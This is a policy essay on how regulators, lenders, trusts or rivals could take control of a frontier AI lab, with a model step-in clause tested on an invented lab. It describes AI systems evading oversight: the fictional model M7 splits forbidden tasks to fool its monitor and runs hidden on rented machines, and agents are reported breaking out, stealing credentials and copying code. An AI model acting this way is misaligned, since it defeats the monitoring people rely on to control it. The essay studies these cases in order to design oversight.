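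Suppliers also have strong reasons to keep a lab running. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its November share offering disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Some suppliers are investors too. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it financing, and bought about $1 billion of its shares on 20 November. Google, another supplier, bought about $10 billion. But Google also competes with Anthropic by training its own frontier models, so it would have reasons both to keep Anthropic running and to shut it down.

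Chipmakers have less direct power. Nvidia, the largest, said in 2025 that its chips contained no kill switches, so its main option is to refuse to sell a lab more chips. That would not affect a model already running.

### Lenders and insurers

Companies that build AI data centres often borrow against their chips and the rent customers have promised to pay. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents computing to AI labs, raised $2.3 billion this way in 2023. If a borrower defaults, its secured lenders can usually seize and sell the chips, or take over the subsidiary that owns them.

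The borrower is often the lab's landlord, not the lab. In that case, the lab could break all its own safety rules without giving the lenders any right to act. The lenders' security also covers machines and rental contracts, not model weights, although a repossessed server might hold a copy of them. No lender appears to have seized a frontier lab's data centre. A lender that did would probably look for a tenant who could pay the rent, and the same lab might be the best candidate.

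A lab's loan contracts could include a safety trigger, and a direct agreement like those in PFI projects could let the lenders appoint a manager. But lenders would have little reason to use this power while the lab was repaying its loans. Insurers are better placed to give early warning, because they can demand inspections before covering a lab and raise the premium if they find problems. But they can't run the lab, and a catastrophe could cost far more than the policy would pay out.

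### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Outsiders have weak incentives to step in, so it is attractive to give the right to people inside the company whose job is to protect the public. Anthropic and OpenAI both have bodies with this job. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can actually say no in such companies when safety and profit conflict.

Who could step in at Anthropic depends partly on the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors in consultation with it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for the share offering, the trust holds a special class of stock that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors.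 The seven co-founders get 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Business partners such as suppliers mostly hold shares with no vote.

The trust can't run Anthropic itself, because the filing denies it any authority over day-to-day management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). It would have to work through the board, replacing its directors with people willing to replace the chief executive. In principle that could be quick, but the trustees would first need to find the new directors and a manager the staff would accept.

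The trust has not always had a working majority on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found in early October that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. If the trust's directors had wanted to overrule him, he could have cast the deciding vote.

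It is also unclear when others could overrule the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees do so together. A takeover would therefore be hard if the staff sided with the founders, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block major decisions but that Anthropic has not disclosed the terms that govern it. Without those terms, the public can't check what counts as a major decision.

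The trust has appointed directors, but there is no public record of it removing one or blocking a decision. Its appointees have more experience running large institutions than doing AI research. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, names the two members of the board's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That criticism may be unfair to people who can hire experts, but they would need to hire them before an emergency.

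### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI's non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has clearer powers because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on them. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The two attorneys general agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI.

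The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives OpenAI's foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a right of approval over the company's safety decisions. It can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds, so it doesn't have to prove that anyone broke a rule.

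The committee has used this power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates who criticised the restructuring, quotes court testimony in May by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He said the committee had formally requested two model delays and caused others by asking for more information, and that the company had not resisted. This is better evidence than exists for most powers over AI labs, though Kolter was describing his own committee and the details are not public.

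Its role in the Hugging Face break-out is much less clear. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation, but it has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs in May and June. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. A few part-time directors can refuse to approve a release that someone brings to them, but they can't watch thousands of internal tests. The memorandum could help because it requires the company to supply the foundation with staff and access to models, and the foundation's board makes the final decision on what the foundation reasonably needs.

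The foundation could go further and replace the company's board, which is the closest thing to a takeover right at any frontier lab. But as of September, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so most of them would have to vote to remove themselves. The undertakings required a second director to sit only on the foundation's board within a year of the restructuring (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). OpenAI had not named one by early September, with less than two months left. The foundation also owns a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion, which would probably lose value if the foundation halted an important model, a conflict that Anthropic's trustees do not have.

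The attorneys general also have some power. California's must receive 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or to a weakening of its special shares, and can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review the plan. If OpenAI breaks the memorandum, a San Francisco court can hear the dispute. OpenAI can't cancel the memorandum on its own, so it is harder to escape than a safety framework the company can rewrite. But the memorandum requires only advance notice of a material change to the safety committee's authority, and it doesn't let an attorney general appoint a manager.

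Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal. It could weaken again if OpenAI sells shares to the public. The campaign wants the company to confirm that the foundation's powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive such a sale.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it does. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

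The clause is almost the reverse of a step-in right, because OpenAI would help the leading lab instead of someone taking control of a dangerous one. OpenAI alone would judge whether the clause's trigger had been met and whether the rival was careful enough. The clause does not specify who would direct OpenAI's staff or computers afterwards.

The charter's clause on stepping aside is still formally in force. The charter remains on OpenAI's website, and California's memorandum requires the company to publish it as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. However, the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 did not mention stepping aside (Euronews, 2026). OpenAI has never invoked the clause, and forcing it to do so would be hard because a rival lab has no contract to enforce and a court would struggle to decide whether that lab was "value-aligned". An attorney general might argue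 that OpenAI had abandoned a principle it had agreed to follow, but the memorandum doesn't clearly require OpenAI to act on this clause. Altman expects OpenAI to have an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of 2026, so he is unlikely to conclude soon that another lab is ahead.

### Could a competitor be a safe controller?

A rival lab is the only outsider that already employs people who know how to run frontier models. It could understand a training run in days, while a receiver might need months. The FDIC relies on similar industry expertise when it sells a failed bank to a competitor.

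A rival lab that stepped in would gain from doing the job badly. Frontier models lose their lead so quickly that a competitor could win the market by being slow to hand back control. The rival's engineers would also see the lab's research and remember what they learned. Competition law might forbid the arrangement without a special exemption. The risk to the public could also grow if a careless rival became more capable by learning the lab's methods.

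Some rules would reduce these temptations. The rival could lend individual engineers to an independent receiver, who would pay them and decide what they could see. The engineers could be limited to freezing the project and guarding the weights, and barred from competing work for a period afterwards. Labs have cooperated in milder ways before, as when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for dangerous behaviour in 2025 and published the results. Under rules like these, a competitor's staff could be very useful while the receiver controlled the project. It is hard to think of a safe way to give a competitor that control.

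Another approach, which Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, is to make the other frontier labs cover the remaining damages if a lab causes a catastrophe and can't pay them all. The model is the American system in which insurers pay the claims of a failed insurer. Riskier labs would owe a larger share, based on measures such as their computing power and AI revenue.

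Suppose an accident causes $500 billion of damage and the lab responsible can pay $200 billion. Three other labs with risk shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would owe $150 billion, $90 billion and $60 billion of the remaining $300 billion. If the first lab thought there was a 1% chance of such an accident each year, its expected cost would be $1.5 billion a year, so it could afford to spend a lot on persuading its competitor to be careful.

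Friedman hopes that labs would respond by sharing safety tools and agreeing to outside audits. But a lab might take more risks if its rivals shared the cost of any damages. Friedman's main answer is to make the rivals pay only after the responsible lab has run out of money, though he recognises that bankrupting a lab could send its staff and technology to someone less scrupulous. He suggests alternatives such as setting a fixed damages threshold or treating the rivals' payments as loans.

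The proposal would give labs that fear a huge bill a financial reason to report real dangers at their rivals. They would still have a commercial reason to exaggerate small ones, so their warnings should go to an independent inspector instead of triggering a takeover directly. The labs might also be unable to pay for the damage. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and a disaster on that scale could bankrupt them all.

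### The power a controller would gain

The most serious objection to a takeover right is that whoever takes charge of a leading lab, competent or not, gains the use of its models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and they stole internal credentials and copied private code without anyone telling them to. A controller who could direct such agents would have a powerful weapon. Altman has written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer is for nobody to have the ring.

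A takeover would only transfer this power, which a lab's managers already have, but it matters who receives it. Unlike a receiver or trustee, a government has an army and a police force, and it may want to use a model's dangerous abilities more than it wants to contain them. In 2026 the US government threatened to make Anthropic drop its last two limits on Claude's use, and later restricted two of the company's models on security grounds. Those decisions may be consistent, but they suggest that if an official took over a lab for safety reasons, colleagues would soon ask to use it for other purposes. A takeover power could also tempt a government to find a safety breach at a lab that had refused to cooperate.

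The key that unlocks a model's weights could be split so that no single party can use it. For example, a key can be divided among five people so that any three can rebuild it but any two learn nothing about it. In the standard method, each person receives one point on a parabola, and the key is the height at which the parabola crosses the vertical axis. Three points determine the parabola, but any two points fit every possible key. A court, an agency, the lab's trust, an outside auditor and the controller could hold one share each. This protects stored copies well but a running model less well, because the machines have to decrypt the weights to use them, and someone with deep enough access might copy them.

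The rules could also let the controller restrict the models but not use them. It would be barred from training a new model, deploying an existing one for its own purposes or giving the weights to anyone else, and the ban would last for the whole takeover, not just until a judge's first ruling. The controller would then have much less to gain from abusing the right. But some repairs would be impossible without further permission, and the power to restrict the models would still give the controller a lot of bargaining power. For example, a government in control could offer to lift a restriction in return for a military contract.

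Time limits would reduce that bargaining power if only someone other than the controller could renew the restriction. The law requires no such renewal at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Judges could approve each renewal, though they may defer to officials who cite national security. Regular public reports on who had used the models, and for what, would help outsiders notice abuse. Some details would have to stay secret for a while, and a dishonest controller could leave things out, so the auditor should keep its own copy of the access logs.

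All of these limits work better against a private controller, which a court can punish, than against a government, which can change the law. Dividing the roles would make abuse harder for a government too. An agency could request the takeover, a judge could approve it, and a receiver with no right to use the models could carry it out. The agency would then need both the judge and the receiver to cooperate if it wanted to use a safety takeover to acquire the lab's technology. This process would be slower, so the agency would still need a power to pause a dangerous activity by itself for a few days while the judge considered the request.

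## A step-in clause tested on an invented AI lab

A clause of about a page could let an agency request a takeover, a judge approve it and a receiver carry it out. No lab has signed anything like the illustrative clause below, and Congress would have to pass a law before the agency named in it could use it.

### The clause

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) holds the step-in right. An outside inspector works permanently inside the lab. The controller, who keeps a small team ready, is one of three people CAISI and the lab agree on when the lab signs.

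| Part | Terms | Taken from |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model enters another organisation's systems without permission, or evades the lab's own monitoring outside a test designed to provoke this | The July FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident, simplified |
| Step 1: pause | After one credible alarm, from the inspector or any employee, CAISI can pause the activity for 72 hours | OpenAI's procedure for pausing work soon after an alert |
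| Step 2: repair order | If a second team confirms the alarm by different methods, the lab must stop using the model and repair the fault within seven days | The recovery plans that weak US banks must write |
| Step 3: takeover | If the lab misses the deadline, defies an order or obstructs the inspector, CAISI can ask a federal judge to appoint the controller. The judge can decide on paper within a day | Regulators' power to seize a solvent bank that defies an order or conceals records |
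| Permitted acts | Shut down the model, secure its weights, keys and logs, direct staff, and spend the lab's money on the repair | The Rikers manager, whose powers cover only the matters in the contempt ruling |
| Forbidden acts | Use the models for anything else, copy weights elsewhere, sell assets, show research to outsiders, or delete anything without the judge's permission | The nursing-home rule against conflicts of interest, extended to models |
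| Review | A full hearing within five days. CAISI must prove its case, and the old board keeps its own lawyers | The FRONTIER Act's hearing, moved to a court and speeded up |
| Cost | The lab pays. If the judge finds that the trigger was not met, CAISI pays a daily sum agreed in advance | PFI contracts, which split the cost of a step-in by fault |
| Expiry | 30 days, renewable by the judge, but never more than 90 days after the first pause. No second takeover on the same facts | The FRONTIER Act's 90-day orders and its ban on repeating a provisional order on the same facts |
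| Handback | The inspector certifies that the cause is known, that the repair has survived 14 days of tests and that every copy of the weights is accounted for | Rikers, where a separate monitor judges the manager's work |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) counts a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The step-in clause drops this condition because nobody could determine within an hour whether it had been met, so some harmless deceptions will lead to a pause.

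After 90 days the managers get everything back, even if the model has failed its handback tests, in which case it stays off under an ordinary stop order. The deadline is fixed because a controller who could stay until the repair was perfect might never leave.

### A model that evades its monitor

Northmere is an invented AI lab with 1,200 employees. Its newest model, M7, is only for internal use and writes most of the company's code. Real labs also rely on models they have not released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic used one heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release it.

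At Northmere, a separate program called the monitor reads M7's actions and blocks suspicious ones. Engineers discover that M7 has learned to break a forbidden task into pieces that each look harmless. The chief executive decides to keep using M7 while staff improve the monitor, because turning M7 off would delay the next model by two months. One engineer disagrees and goes to the inspector.

Without the clause, the government might not find out for months. The FRONTIER Act would require Northmere to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the company could argue that M7's tricks did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. Large developers would also have to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

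| Time | What happens | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The engineer shows the inspector six cases of evasion | The engineer, who may lose their job |
| Hour 1 | CAISI pauses M7's coding work, and the inspector copies the logs | The staff on duty, who enter the command |
| Day 2 | A second team finds 41 cases in three weeks. CAISI orders Northmere to stop using M7 and repair it within seven days | Evaluators who can start at once |
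| Day 4 | The inspector finds M7 running under another name on rented machines | The cloud company, which supplies its usage records |
| Day 5 | A judge appoints the controller, who blocks large transfers, takes over the administrator accounts and shuts down both copies of M7 | The cloud company, the security staff and about six engineers who know where everything runs |
| Day 10 | The judge holds the full hearing and lets the controller stay | Northmere's staff, as witnesses |
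| Day 19 | A panel of three experts reports that a better monitor would not be enough and that M7 needs retraining | The researchers who trained M7 |
| Day 35 | The judge renews the takeover. The controller hands back everything except M7 and the machines it runs on | The managers |
| Day 65 | The judge renews it again, and tests of the retrained M7 begin | The alignment researchers |
| Day 90 | M7 has evaded the monitor twice in the final fortnight and fails. The controller leaves, and a stop order keeps M7 off | The managers, who must now obey the order |

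At the hearing, Northmere's lawyers argue that the program on the rented machines was a different model. The judge can check this quickly by comparing the files and training records. The lawyers also point out that M7 has harmed nobody, but the clause does not require harm.

Their third, more technical argument is that the 41 evasions were ordinary error. M7 took two million actions in those three weeks, so the rate was about 0.002%. The judge can't tell whether they are right and leaves the question to the panel. For now it is enough that evasion occurred, that an independent team confirmed it and that Northmere broke the repair order.

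Northmere's best argument is that the judge could order it to obey and threaten its executives with prison. The judge rejects this because the managers who hid one copy of M7 would also be the ones reporting whether other copies existed. A different judge might well have given them another chance.

### Five premises

The argument for a right like this depends on five premises:

1. People can recognise the danger before it does serious harm.
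2. The managers are part of the obstacle.
3. A stop order would not be enough.
4. A controller would do better than the managers.
5. The right would not do more harm than good overall.

The facts of the Northmere case were chosen to make the first four look true. Changing one fact at a time gives a better idea of when they hold.

### If the alarm is false or the managers cooperate

The incidents of summer 2026 give some support to the first premise. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models in its cyber tests. These actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. People could spot them because the models left records. A model that is good at evading monitors leaves fewer records, so the 41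 cases found at Northmere are a minimum count.

Suppose instead that the engineer was wrong, and M7 was splitting up its tasks because a software update had limited the length of its commands. The second team finds this out on day 2, and the pause ends. Northmere has lost two days of M7's coding work, the same as it would have lost under a stop order, so the takeover power has brought no benefit in this case.

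It would be worse if the second team made the same mistake. At the error rates assumed earlier for two independent checks, about one confirmed alarm in six would be false. Managers who were sure of their innocence might then ignore the repair order, and CAISI could take over for that alone. To prevent that, they would need to obey the order while challenging it in court, even though they were right about M7.

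The second premise often fails, because labs sometimes stop by themselves. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic said they were pausing some evaluations after their models broke out of tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August, Sam Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

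The government can sometimes get what it wants from an AI lab just by asking. Officials asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, according to Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* notes that the model apparently went to only a small set of American companies at first.

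If Northmere's chief executive had switched M7 off when the engineers first reported the problem, neither the clause nor a stop order would have been needed. A supporter of the clause could reply that managers cooperate partly because they know their company could be taken over if they don't. That may be true, but these companies cooperated when nobody had a right to take them over.

Companies may also cooperate less often as cooperation requires larger sacrifices. Fortune (2026) quotes an AI researcher who says commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors keep companies building. Delaying a release is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the model that writes most of a company's code.

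### If a copy is abroad or key staff resign

The July FRONTIER Act would provide an unusually strong stop order. The order would cover internal use and the renamed copy of M7, and it could let M7 run if specified safeguards were in place. If Northmere disobeyed, the attorney general could go to court on day 4, and the judge would have to order compliance even without the usual proof of irreparable harm. Executives facing up to ten years in prison would probably switch M7 off by day 5, the day the controller arrives under the clause.

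The clause therefore has the narrow advantage of letting the controller search for hidden copies and protect the logs without relying on the managers. An inspector with complete access to the computing records and a working off switch could do much of this too. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, would require certain companies to maintain the technical ability to shut systems down. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, officials could order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. If the inspector could use that switch, CAISI would seldom need a controller to stop a model.

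Suppose Northmere also keeps a copy of M7 in a subsidiary's data centre abroad. The FRONTIER Act's order would legally bind the subsidiary, but an American court could have trouble enforcing it there. If headquarters holds the only keys that decrypt the weights, a controller with the parent company's administrator accounts can cut off the subsidiary's access to them. In that case, the step-in clause is clearly better than a stop order that disloyal managers would have to carry out. If the subsidiary has its own keys, neither the clause nor the order would be much use until a foreign court helped.

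The fourth premise depends on which staff stay. If 15 of the 40 engineers who run M7 resign on day 6, the controller can still keep it switched off and guard the weights, provided the security staff remain. The retraining probably stops. If it does, M7 stays off past day 90, and the takeover achieves the same result as a stop order, with better security but at a higher cost.

Money would help a little. A June draft of the federal legislation, summarised by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay critical technical experts more than the normal federal scale. A standing team of 40 people at $500,000 each would cost $20 million a year, within that budget. The team could freeze a model, but few of its members could repair one that its own makers had failed to fix.

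### If a rival is close or the holder is political

Now suppose another lab is three weeks behind Northmere. It catches up on day 21, two weeks before the judge first considers renewing the takeover. If the rival is just as careful, Northmere's shareholders lose money but the public may lose little. If it is less careful, the public gets a model much like M7 from a lab with worse monitoring.

This can happen quickly. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that within hours of the Pentagon cutting its use of Claude in February, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. A week after OpenAI slowed Astra in August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed its safeguards. Anthropic may have been right, but a lab that stops can't count on its rivals to stop too.

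A close rival is as much of a problem for a stop order as for a takeover, because both keep M7 off. The clause might limit the damage slightly, since the controller has to return on day 35 the rest of the company, which a good stop order would never have affected. The better remedy is to apply the same trigger to every lab, which requires a statute. Even then, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, an inspector has no company to work in if anyone can download the model and run it.

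In the last variant, the White House wants to punish Northmere for refusing a surveillance contract, and CAISI's director complies. The clause lets the director act for 72 hours on the basis of a single alarm. After that, CAISI needs a second team to confirm the evasion, and a takeover also requires misconduct by the lab and a judge's approval. Northmere would be far better protected than Anthropic was in June, when officials published no evidence.

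But a government that got past those checks could put a controller of its choice inside the lab, since CAISI picks from the agreed list. The ban on using the models would then depend on the judge's willingness to enforce it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early-warning system, suggests purpose limits, oversight boards and sunset clauses to guard against similar abuse by the state. These would help, but if the holder has a political motive, a narrow stop order is safer than the clause because it gives officials less to misuse.

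### Hiding bad results

A lab could respond to the clause by concealing problems from the day it signed. Suppose that reporting M7's evasions would cost Northmere $50 million in lost work, while a takeover after a failed cover-up would cost $400 million. Concealment would then cost less on average if the chance of discovery were below 50 ÷ 400, or 12.5%. These figures are invented, but the calculation shows that drafters can discourage concealment by raising the chance of discovery or lowering the cost of reporting problems.

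Banks have also been tempted to make a number look better when crossing a threshold would have serious consequences. The economists Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren found in 2005 that troubled Japanese banks had lent more to their weakest borrowers to avoid reporting losses on old loans. Banks whose reported capital was close to the legal minimum did this more than others.

Outsiders already suspect AI labs of something similar. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that AI companies had "not been fully transparent" about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

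A lab can also avoid bad results by not looking for them. The FRONTIER Act would ban knowingly false statements in the report a developer publishes when it deploys a model to others, but Northmere never deploys M7, so it doesn't have to publish one. The clause would need to set a minimum standard for internal monitoring and let the inspector run tests without warning.

Protecting whistleblowers is probably the best way to raise the chance of discovery. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, compared with 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator. But 82% of the employees who were named said they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties. According to FPF, the June draft of the federal AI legislation protected employees who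 report problems. The July bill left those protections out, so Northmere's engineer would be taking a serious risk.

Leniency gives a lab less to lose by reporting its own problems. If an early report cut Northmere's loss from $50 million to $20 million, concealment would pay only if the chance of discovery was below 5%. American aviation has used this idea since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations don't qualify.

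Competition authorities go further and do not prosecute the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. The economist Nathan Miller found in 2009 that after the US government strengthened this policy in 1993, discoveries of cartels rose and then fell below their earlier level. This suggests that the authorities caught more cartels at first and that fewer formed afterwards. The result is encouraging, but an AI lab may have no partner in wrongdoing who could confess first.

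The clause could promise that a lab that reports an event within 72 hours will face only a pause and a repair order, unless it then defies them. The promise should not cover a second failure of the same kind, or a careless lab could keep avoiding harsher measures just by reporting each failure on time.

### Rescue, investors and relocation

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. The economists Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache studied data from 61 countries for 1980 to 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where institutions were weak. Depositors who know they will get their money back have less reason to avoid a reckless bank.

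Northmere's customers and suppliers might relax in the same way if they expected a controller to keep its services running. The managers have less reason to relax, because a takeover suspends their authority and the lab pays for it. The danger would grow if the government started covering a lab's debts, as it did at British Steel. The clause should therefore provide no public money except compensation for mistakes.

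Investors would worry about those mistakes. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were safe. If a mistaken takeover happened once in 20 years and cost a $200 billion lab $2 billion, the expected cost would be $100 million a year, or 0.05% of the lab's value. Investors could accept that, but they might be more afraid of a politically motivated takeover, which is much harder to price.

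Compensation agreed in advance would reassure them, but it could also make CAISI's director hesitate in a real emergency. If the agreed sum is $15 million a day and the judge ends a mistaken takeover at the hearing, after five days, CAISI owes $75 million, which is three-quarters of the annual budget in the June draft. A fund that all the labs pay into, like the one for banks, would avoid this problem.

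Bank investors already accept that regulators can wipe out their investments over a weekend, but banks get deposit insurance in return. AI labs would want something too, and Congress could offer to limit their liability for accidents they had promptly reported, though that would bring back some of the moral hazard.

A lab could also refuse to sign, or move to a country that didn't ask it to. Shipowners have avoided stricter rules for decades by registering their ships abroad. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than two-fifths of the world's shipping tonnage, although few of the owners are based there. Ports in other countries responded by inspecting foreign ships and detaining unsafe ones, so an owner who wants to trade in Europe can't escape its safety checks by changing flags.

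The equivalent for AI would be to apply the clause to any lab that sells to Americans, wherever it is based. But M7 is for internal use, so a lab abroad could keep a similar model off the American market. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests linking oversight to export controls. A lab abroad might then have to accept an inspector before buying the most advanced American chips, which it needs even if it never sells the model it trains on them.
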